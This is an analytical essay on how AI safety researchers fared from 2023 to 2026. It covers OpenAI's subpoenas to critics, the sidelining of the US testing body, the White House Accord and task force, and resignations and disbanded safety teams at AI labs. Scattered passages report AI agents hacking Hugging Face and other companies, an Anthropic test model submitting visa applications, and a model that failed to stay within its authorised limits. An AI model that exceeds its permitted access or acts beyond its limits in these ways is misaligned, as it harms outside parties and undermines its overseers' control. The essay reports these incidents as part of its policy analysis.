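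The test is imperfect. Amodei's essay appeared less than three weeks before the quarter ended, and donors might have given to the nonprofit arm, which doesn't disclose them. Building the Future had no money to report in September and then began buying advertisements, so it must have raised money in October. Brockman's donation also fell through because his employees were angry about the campaign against Bores, not because he had become more open to a slowdown. Still, the clearest case in these records of one side provoking the other is the opposite of what was predicted. Leading the Future attacked a safety advocate, and donors who cared about AI safety, including some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, responded by funding its opponents.

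## Subpoenas and government decisions affecting safety organisations

Subpoenas and government orders can do things a super PAC can't, such as force a safety group to hand over its emails or stop government scientists from publishing. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to nonprofits that had criticised it. The Trump administration renamed the US body that tests AI models twice, and between the two changes told it to stop issuing public reports. Yet in September 2026 the administration persuaded AI companies to promise outside audits, which safety advocates had wanted since at least the fight over SB 1047.

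### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Either side in a lawsuit can use subpoenas to demand documents from outsiders who may have relevant evidence. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was fighting the company in court over its plan to become a for-profit business. Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety laws, backed his effort to block the change.

In early August 2025, OpenAI served two subpoenas on Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, one addressed to Encode and the other to Calvin himself (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). On the evening of 19 August, a man arrived with legal papers at the home of Tyler Johnston, the only employee of the Midas Project. The organisation had published a 50-page report on how OpenAI had changed since its early years (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*).

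Calvin made the matter public in October. In his account, reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, he allows that OpenAI might have been acting in good faith when it asked Encode about its funders and any contact with Musk. But OpenAI also sent a sheriff's deputy to his home and asked for his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Legislators were still debating SB 53, the California safety bill that Encode supported, and Calvin accused OpenAI of using an unrelated lawsuit to intimidate the bill's supporters. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, the company also wanted the Midas Project's communications with journalists and lawmakers.

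Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company was preserving evidence for its dispute with Musk and looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on making it consistent with other standards. In a statement quoted in The Verge's *OpenAI allegedly sent police to an AI regulation advocate's door*, he added that deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers.

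Kwon's explanation fits some of the demands better than others. Encode had taken Musk's side, so it was reasonable to ask whether he was paying for its work. Calvin's messages to legislators about a state bill had no obvious connection to OpenAI's corporate structure. But lawyers often ask for more than they expect to get, so an excessive demand doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted to frighten anyone. Both recipients denied any link to Musk. Johnston said his group had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and had described him as running xAI so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison".

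The subpoena did more harm to the Midas Project than taking up its one employee's time. In *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*, Johnston complained that insurers refused to cover the group, citing news coverage. He suggested that making an organisation uninsurable can restrain its speech, as intimidation can, but offered no evidence that OpenAI intended this.

If OpenAI intended to silence the two groups, it failed. Encode formally objected and refused to hand over the private messages. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 less than two months after Calvin received his subpoenas. Both groups were still active a year later, with Encode supporting the July 2026 employee statement and Johnston studying hostile tweets. The episode also embarrassed OpenAI among its own staff. Joshua Achiam, an employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career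 by saying so.

Calls to pause AI are an unlikely cause of the subpoenas. Calvin attributes them to SB 53, which would not have stopped anyone from training a model, and Kwon attributes them to the Musk lawsuit. The statement calling for a ban on superintelligence came out two months after the subpoenas. Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter, but his dispute with OpenAI was about its change from a nonprofit into a business.

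### How the US testing body lost its public voice

The US AI Safety Institute began in November 2023 under President Biden's executive order on AI, as part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes its original job as assessing AI risks, publishing safety benchmarks and running a consortium on responsible development. In 2024 it hired as its head of AI safety Paul Christiano, who had run the OpenAI team that studied how to make language models do what people intend. The institute's consortium had more than 200 members by then, including universities, unions and nonprofits, according to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*.

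About eight months after the first pause letter, the institute gave safety researchers government posts that had not existed before. That doesn't prove the letter helped, because ChatGPT's success had also drawn governments' attention. But anyone who blames the letter for what later happened to the institute would, by the same reasoning, have to credit it for the institute's founding, which came much sooner after the letter.

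In 2025, after Trump took office, the AI Safety Institute told its research partners to drop "AI safety" from their work. On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) because, he said, "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that CAISI's main tasks were largely unchanged. It would still test models for dangerous abilities and make voluntary agreements with their developers.

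Other groups outside government may have lost more than safety researchers did. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, notes that the new body was to be "industry's primary point of contact", while the old one was also meant to work with universities and civil society. She traces part of the problem to the Biden years, when the institute's planned working group on society and technology became one on safety and security. She feared that discrimination would get less attention as a result.

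The more serious losses came in 2026. In April the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as CAISI's director. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic led to his removal. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In May the Commerce Department removed from its website an announcement that CAISI would test models from Microsoft, Google and xAI. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented a new executive order.

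The stated reason for the halt was the executive order, but there was also a dispute over who should judge dangerous models. Anthropic's Mythos could carry out cyberattacks, and Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted testing to give more weight to security. A national-security memo from the same week named security officials in its section on AI threats and left out CAISI. Civilian researchers therefore lost influence while officials were taking at least one danger from AI more seriously, whereas in Bostrom's sequence officials first play the danger down.

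OpenAI, a frontier developer, supported the testing body CAISI, telling officials that it was important and that they should preserve its power. David Sacks warned that excessive testing, whoever ran it, could slow the release of new models. So the main rivals of CAISI's safety researchers were officials who wanted to do similar work in secret.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that by then the administration had sidelined CAISI without threatening to close it. The government had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI's staff seem to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities, but the results apparently had little effect on the decision. No law requires federal officials or AI companies to act on CAISI's findings.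 Christiano was still CAISI's head of AI safety after its change of name.

### Moving closer to the White House

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as far as the law allowed. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* points out that the technology itself had not changed. By 12 October the testing body had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

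That day CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. An official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI.

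The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* described the arrangement in early November as an informal request that the centre's officials report to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who declined to be named. The centre, which had a budget of $10 million a year, still had no permanent director and published no research, although members of Congress had begun asking in August why the reports had stopped.

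Some critics of the new arrangement fear that political appointees could alter or suppress a finding that a popular American model is dangerous. Others think a small office might gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being close to the president. The hopeful view has some support, because CAISSI had not had much influence while it reported only through the Commerce Department. A larger budget, or a release decision that plainly followed the centre's advice, would support it further. But without published reports, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the White House is following the centre's advice or overruling it.

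The calls of late 2026 can't have started this process. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre around April, well before the employees' statement in July or Amodei's essay in September. Burns lost his job in April too. He suffered the kind of loss Bostrom's fourth link describes, but the most likely cause was his connection with Anthropic.

CAISI kept testing models but lost the right to tell the public what it had found. This matters most to researchers elsewhere who had used its reports. Gun research faced a different problem after the Dickey Amendment, when officials could not be sure what Congress would let them fund.

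### Britain's institute under the same pressures

The British government received the same calls for a pause and also removed "safety" from the name of its testing body in 2025, but what happened afterwards was very different.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Name before 2025 | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
| Name given in 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | AI Security Institute |
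| Yearly budget | $10 million | About six to eight times as much |
| Staff | Much smaller | More than three times as many |
| Vulnerabilities credited in developers' documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable | None | Several |
| Direct regulatory powers | None | None |

Transformer reports that the British budget is almost six times the American one, while the Associated Press puts it at about eight times. The two reports may have used different years or exchange rates.

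A new name is therefore poor evidence that a government has abandoned safety research. Both governments made the same change, and one of them kept funding an institute that finds weaknesses in the leading models. Those weaknesses become public when OpenAI and Anthropic list them in the documents that accompany a release.

People who want CAISSI closer to the White House can also take some encouragement from the British institute. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. A former AI chief at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director. The institute has contributed to public documents despite these ties. But it had far more staff and money than CAISSI, so it may have been better able to keep a role of its own.

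The change of government in Washington and the administration's quarrel with Anthropic seem to have done more harm to the American body than calls for a pause did. If those calls had been enough to turn governments against their safety researchers, British researchers would probably have suffered too. The comparison is imperfect, because most frontier developers are American and Britain has less of an industry to protect.

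### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump met technology executives at the White House, and six of them signed a one-page pledge called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

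The companies promised "four layers of controls and audits". These include their own evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and try to keep their systems from hacking into other people's computers. Trump called the pledge "morally binding", but it seems to have no legal force. In November his administration had not yet said how it would monitor whether the companies kept their word.

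Amodei had asked for more than the Accord provides 17 days earlier. Its outside audits resemble his proposal for evaluators inside the companies, and its regular meetings give the industry somewhere to coordinate on safety, but it does not call for a slowdown. Trump has also ruled out federal regulation of AI, even though some company leaders had asked for it that month.

The result looks much like Bostrom's counterweight, in which people who refuse a pause offer something more acceptable instead. The Associated Press reports that Trump made a series of policy changes after Coxon's resignation. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* mentions Amodei's call as background, but also reports that concern had grown after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked other companies.

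Those incidents might have been enough to produce the Accord. But OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Trump did not assemble the executives until the end of September. The delay gives some reason to think that the public warnings of early September mattered. The midterm elections, then five weeks away, may also have mattered.

Whether safety researchers gain anything from the audits depends on whom the companies hire. The outside auditor could be METR, whose staff study how models might escape control, or an accounting firm that checks whether the company followed its own procedures.

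### Who sits on the Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) notes that Clayton has no background in the technology industry. The three other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office.

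Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, also lists JD Vance, Pete Hegseth and Scott Bessent as members of the task force. Participants from outside the government include Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Officials told the Journal that the task force would leave the industry mainly responsible for managing risk. Clayton warned that "the risk of not being first is high", meaning that the United States would be in more danger if a rival such as China took the lead.

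The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, or until mid-February 2027, to report. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological threats and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". Many safety researchers work on model control, and the task force would have had little reason to ask about it if it thought the danger was imaginary.

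The choice of author is less promising for them. The White House named Sacks and Kratsios as co-chairs when it announced the council's first members that spring. Those members included Zuckerberg, Huang, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Google co-founder Sergey Brin. Zuckerberg and Huang signed the Accord, so they belong to the body that will advise on how to hold their own companies accountable. The Key Executives noted that earlier versions of the council had generally included more scientists and fewer executives with political ties to the president.

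Safety researchers could still be heard, though there is no guarantee that anyone will follow their advice. Trump wants the task force to deal with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. He doesn't mention researchers as a separate group, but a safety nonprofit could take part as a public interest group, and researchers at Anthropic or OpenAI could advise through their employers. The three CAISSI officials might have the most direct route, since the plan was for them to report to Kratsios, who co-chairs the council writing the study.

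Meanwhile the task force began to act on a measure safety researchers had long recommended. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Michael will build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about hacks, security breaches and similar problems. The leaders told companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. According to the White House, though, participants did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

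Incident reporting is one of the process rules that Casper and colleagues wanted governments to adopt at once. Michael is in charge of it, although a month earlier he had joined the administration's attacks on effective altruism. Policy may be moving towards the researchers' position while their critics run it, much as federal radiation limits tightened while Gofman and Tamplin were losing their funding.

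### Inquiries by Congress and the tax authorities

Congress was also investigating AI in September 2026, but the best-known inquiries targeted OpenAI. On 10 September the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face, and the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies information about its models. Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* links the lawmakers' concern partly to Coxon, who had resigned two days before.

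Hawley based his accusations on work by safety researchers. His letter to OpenAI cited the August investigation by METR and Redwood Research as evidence that the company had continued testing despite knowing that its agents were misbehaving, which he called "reckless". He asked 16 questions and wanted answers by 1 October. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) doubted that the company would comply or that much regulation would follow. The magazine's publisher has sued OpenAI over copyright. Even if the investigation leads nowhere, Hawley, the Republican chairman of a Senate subcommittee, treated two safety nonprofits as authorities shortly before the administration attacked the movement that had funded much of their field.

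Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, complained that the safety groups METR and Redwood had depended too much on OpenAI for their report. He said that the company had chosen the investigators and given them only six days of supervised access, and that they admitted they could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis. Casar was also the House sponsor of a bill, announced that week by Senator Sanders, to ban superintelligent AI and to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

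On 22 September Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the House committees on taxation and on China, wrote to Bessent and the head of the Internal Revenue Service about some opponents of data centres. They asked whether tax-exempt groups had served Chinese interests or hidden the source of foreign money. *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026), in the conservative outlet RedState, says that they accused a network tied to Neville Roy Singham, a billionaire based in Shanghai, of moving $278 million into American advocacy groups.

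This request is the closest of the acts described here to a reaction against demands for a halt. The chairmen cited a study that linked the Party for Socialism and Liberation to 21 campaigns in 14 states, and said these campaigns had contributed to ten moratoria on data centres and one permanent ban. But their stated complaint was about foreign money, and three groups in the network had already refused document requests and received subpoenas in July. OpenAI found that accounts probably run from China had published posts attacking American data centres. It said the accounts were exploiting existing local disputes, and it did not describe ordinary opponents as foreign agents.

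A wider campaign against nonprofits may have been under way before then. On 2 September, members of the Senate Finance Committee (2026) wrote to Bessent to object to a Treasury plan, reported by the New York Post, to strip left-leaning organisations of their tax exemptions, if possible before the midterms. The organisations named in the letter, such as the Open Society Foundations and the Southern Poverty Law Center, are not AI safety groups. The senators reminded Bessent that it is a crime for senior executive officials to ask the tax agency to audit a particular taxpayer.

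That law does not stop two members of Congress from making such a request, though it may limit what Bessent can do with it. A safety nonprofit that only tests models has little in common with the groups in either letter. One that joined a campaign against data centres, or took money from the same donors, would be more exposed, even if it joined out of fear that humans would lose control of AI.

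## Safety researchers inside AI companies

Frontier developers can reduce the influence of their own safety researchers by closing a team, denying it computing power or holding back a paper. These steps require no subpoena or hostile speech, and managers seldom have to explain them in public. When a researcher leaves and complains, the employer often gives a different account.

### Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru

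Timnit Gebru co-led a team at Google that studied the ethics of AI. In 2020 she, Emily Bender and others wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," a paper on language models that the first pause letter later cited. "Stochastic Parrots" warned about the energy the models use and the prejudices they absorb from their training text. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of the Google employees who had worked on it. She asked who had objected and why, and said that without an answer she would agree on a date to leave. She also complained to colleagues on an internal mailing list about how the company treated women and minorities. In December Google told her it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

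Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that Gebru had sent it for internal review a day before it was due. Gebru saw the order as censorship. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest letter, but Gebru did not return. In February 2021 Google also dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, who had been searching her work files for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said Mitchell had moved confidential documents out of the company.

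This happened two years before the first pause letter, which Gebru later criticised. Google already used language models in its search engine, so it had a commercial reason to dislike the paper. Similar losses after 2023 can therefore be explained without the calls for a pause.

A company can also weaken such teams without meaning to. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and three colleagues interviewed people whose job was to bring ethics into product development at technology companies. The interviewees said that launch dates took priority over their concerns, and that they struggled to quantify their results for managers who rewarded what they could measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up working relationships they relied on. Raising a problem was a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised groups. The paper came out in June 2023, so the interviews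 almost certainly took place before that year's pause letter, when these staff already had little influence.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, less than four months after the letter, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI aimed to solve the problem in four years and promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far. The timing fits Bostrom's idea that a failed call for a pause might bring more money for safety work, although OpenAI's announcement did not mention the letter.

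The promise covered only 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, so the team's share of the total could shrink even if the company kept its promise. If OpenAI's capacity doubled every year, for example, the promised amount would be 10 per cent of the total after one year and 5 per cent after two.

Leike's team at OpenAI seems to have received much less computing power than the company promised. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and never came close to providing the promised share. Sutskever and Leike had both resigned that month. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it would spread the work across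 its other research groups. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do.

Sutskever made no such complaint and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. He had voted to remove Altman as chief executive the previous November, so he may have had reasons other than safety to leave. Leike joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of research, so his departure was a much greater loss for OpenAI's safety work than for the field.

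The computing power that OpenAI promised and then refused is the clearest loss of resources in any of these cases. The most obvious explanation is that OpenAI's product teams wanted the same chips after the success of ChatGPT. The pause letter is harder to blame, because OpenAI made its promise after the letter appeared and broke it only later.

OpenAI later closed two more teams. In October 2024 it broke up its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AI that matches human abilities. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, said he was leaving because he wanted more independence and had found it hard to publish on everything he considered important. OpenAI said it supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry. In February 2026 the company disbanded its small Mission Alignment team, calling this a routine reorganisation, and made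 the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist. Achiam had publicly criticised the company's subpoenas four months earlier. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the new title was a promotion or a polite way of sidelining him.

Brundage's complaint about publishing at OpenAI has a parallel at Google DeepMind. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had begun holding back some papers on generative AI for six months so that competitors could not use them. That restriction also covers ordinary technical research, and would delay the publication of a safety result even if nobody objected to its content.

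### Agreements that kept leavers quiet

Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that former OpenAI employees had said so little about the company because it asked people who left to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Signers could not reveal that the promise existed, and those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and policy at OpenAI, refused when he left that April, expecting to lose about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

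Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it, and that the company had never taken any shares back. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. That summer, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had included promises not to criticise the company, though it had not tied these promises to shares. It said it would not enforce them.

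These agreements covered every kind of criticism, so they are not evidence that either company was singling out safety researchers. But they do make the public record hard to interpret. Former OpenAI employees complained publicly more often after May 2024, partly because they could now do so without risking their savings. A historian who counted only public complaints might conclude that safety researchers' standing collapsed that spring, even though some of the complaints were about earlier years.

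### Resignations in 2026

The best-known resignations of 2026 were by Jacob Coxon at Anthropic and Robert O'Callahan at Google DeepMind, neither of whom was a safety researcher. Four people who worked on safety also left the same two companies that year.

| Person and employer | Work | Main reason given | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | AI safety | Warned that the world was in peril | Poetry |
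| Alex Turner, Google DeepMind | AI safety | A deal with the Pentagon | A statement to a Senate hearing |
| Bilal Chughtai, Google DeepMind | Safety and alignment | Time to avoid catastrophe may be running out | Helping others work on catastrophic risk |
| Josh Engels, Google DeepMind | Safety | Saw AI risk as the most pressing global problem | METR |
| Coxon, Anthropic | Pretraining, the first stage of training a model | Companies are racing towards superintelligence | Left the industry |
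| O'Callahan, Google DeepMind | Tools for designing chips | AI is progressing too fast | His own software projects |

None of the reasons in the table is a funding cut or a job loss. Engels turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*. At METR he planned to study how models become misaligned during training and whether existing safeguards are adequate, and he may have more freedom to publish bad news there.

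Of the six, Turner comes closest to having tried to influence his employer and failed. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. Demis Hassabis, who had co-written the announcement, then told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". In Transformer's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind Pentagon deal then quit*, Turner recalls pointing out the contradiction in an internal channel, where many colleagues said they were disappointed.

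The following January he began urging Google to stop selling cloud services to US immigration agencies, after federal officers shot and killed people. He explains in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that this grew into an effort to keep Google from signing a military AI deal without limits on killer robots and mass surveillance. Kanchwala notes in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* that about 600 employees reportedly opposed the deal, but Google still signed it.

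Google had defended the new principles by arguing that democracies should lead in AI. Turner complained that the company had no firm ethical limits on what its customers could do. Neither argument has much to do with a pause, and the Pentagon's demand for AI did not depend on one.

Coxon instead thought the safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic was inadequate given the pressure the companies were under. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not call the work fake. He had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and he described its efforts as sincere in a Wall Street Journal interview relayed by Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

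Jacob Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* quotes his prediction that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He left the company after only four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. That removes the suspicion that he wanted to raise their value, but it also means he had little time to see how Anthropic makes decisions.

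Neither company immediately answered requests for comment on Coxon's resignation. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* lists the broader reasons developers usually give for carrying on: the benefits may outweigh the risk, researchers must build a dangerous system to learn how to make it safe, and someone less careful would otherwise build one first. Coxon had heard all of these reasons and no longer found them convincing.

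Two senior safety researchers at Anthropic publicly supported parts of his account while still working there. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Nolan. If Marks is right, the difficulty for safety researchers at Anthropic is that managers who already believe in the danger keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less careful rivals.

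### O'Callahan before and after he resigned

O'Callahan's case is unusual because he described his workplace while he was still there. In November 2025, after visiting Google DeepMind offices around the world for three weeks, he reported in *AI And Jesus In Late 2025* (O'Callahan, 2025) that the colleagues he asked generally doubted that human-level AI would do more good than harm, but thought somebody would build it anyway. They talked readily once he raised the subject, but nobody he met had brought it up first. He had heard that some of the strongest critics had left. Several people said they would quit if Google offered erotic chat, and he noticed that this troubled them more than the possibility of extinction.

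At that point he thought it made sense to stay, because his work was a long way from improving AI's abilities. By September 2026 his team was designing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper. Financial Express' *'Want future work to be pro-human'* reports that he found it "practically impossible" to move to a Google project that would not speed AI up. In a post quoted in Infobae's *Un trabajador de Google abandona su puesto por temor a una IA* (2026), he wrote that he had considered trying to change things from the inside but did not expect to have a significant effect.

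Google declined to comment, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌员工因担忧超级智能辞职* (2026), which relays Business Insider's reporting. O'Callahan said his departure had nothing to do with the other resignations or the calls for a slowdown, although it came two weeks after Coxon's thread. He had chosen the date long before because he was going backpacking with friends.

### The people who talk, and the people nobody counts

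O'Callahan's colleagues were willing to talk in private, but it is harder to find people who will talk on camera. In September 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, published video interviews with 12 current or former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50 per cent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. He called that figure "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

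Nanda said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the danger. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Irving told Reuters that companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate, since any of them could stop on its own.

Palisade acknowledges the weaknesses of its sample, which SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes. It had recorded 22 interviews and published 12. It found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety staff are over-represented. The only person from Anthropic is Jeffrey Ladish, who has left the company and has run Palisade. The interviews are mainly about how dangerous AI is, so they reveal less than Ali's study about whether anyone at these companies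 listens to safety staff.

Fewer current employees than former ones take part in such projects, which thezvi attributes to cultural pressure not to talk, and sometimes to a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic. He argues that a company trying to spread fear as marketing would not restrain its most frightened employees. Hubinger and Marks show that the restraint at Anthropic is far from complete, but both hold senior posts, and a junior researcher may feel less free to speak.

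Interviews and resignation letters will make conditions look worse than a random sample of staff would, because unhappy people are more likely to leave and are freer to speak once they have left. These sources are also biased in the other direction, because a researcher whose advice managers quietly ignore for years may never resign or give an interview.

Even a complete list of resignations would not show whether safety researchers were leaving unusually often. That depends on a comparison:

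excess departures = (safety staff who left ÷ all safety staff) − (other researchers who left ÷ all other researchers)

Suppose a company employs 200 safety researchers and 24 of them, or 12 per cent, leave in a year. If 15 per cent of its other researchers also left, safety staff were more likely to stay than their colleagues. If only 5 per cent of the others left, something was probably driving safety staff out. Press coverage of the 24 departures could be the same in either case. Linking the departures to a pause call would also require the rates from before the call, because a growing safety team will have more resignations each year even if conditions stay the same. Developers do not publish these rates.

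In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected every paper on safe AI development they could find from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a large archive of papers, found 80, and sorted them by topic. Human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, accounted for 31 papers, and interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, accounted for 19. They found one paper on deliberately building deceptive models to study them, and none on controlling a model that might be working against its developer.

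Delaney and colleagues think companies have good reason to prefer some safety topics to others. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes a chatbot more helpful to customers. A researcher who works on it is useful to the product team, while one who builds a deceptive model to study deception may only embarrass the company. Safety researchers' standing may therefore depend a good deal on whether their results help sell products.

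The count gives no totals by year, so it can't show whether companies published less after the 2023 letter. It also leaves out unpublished work. A company may keep a safety result secret because the same method would improve a competitor's model, or because an attacker could use it. Some researchers don't want the trouble of writing a paper.

### Training pauses and a shelved model

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own work, as safety researchers had often asked. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused for two weeks part of its training of models meant for release. Both companies also suspended some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The pauses came after the companies' models had broken into real computer systems, and after the employees' letter of 28 July.

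The incidents explain more of this than the letter does. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by the day after the letter came out, OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved in the attack on Hugging Face. The company would very likely have done that without the letter's 1,134 signatures. On 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, then its strongest public release. A lasting change in who makes decisions at OpenAI would probably have delayed that model for longer.

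Safety researchers may still have affected the response through rules written earlier. OpenAI's policy commits it to pause development of a model that reaches the "critical" level of risk until it has better controls. Several outside experts believed the Hugging Face attack might have reached that threshold, although OpenAI had not confirmed this by the end of July. If the policy led to the pause, researchers who had argued for such limits years before had some influence in August 2026, even if they had since left.

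A better sign of influence would be a company deciding to stop because of an internal warning, before its model had hurt anyone outside the company. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest. In late September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had dropped plans for an October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

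But OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares, and a Senate subcommittee was investigating it over the earlier attack, so its lawyers could have recommended the same decision. Holding back a model with similar test results without outside scrutiny would be much stronger evidence of its safety staff's influence.

The employees' letter is weak evidence of their influence. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list of signatories from the day it appeared. Of the 1,134 signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Those near the top of the list include Meta's chief scientist and OpenAI's chief research officer. Signing takes less courage when one's managers have signed, and some employees may have felt obliged to sign. Even so, 267 people, almost a quarter, signed anonymously.

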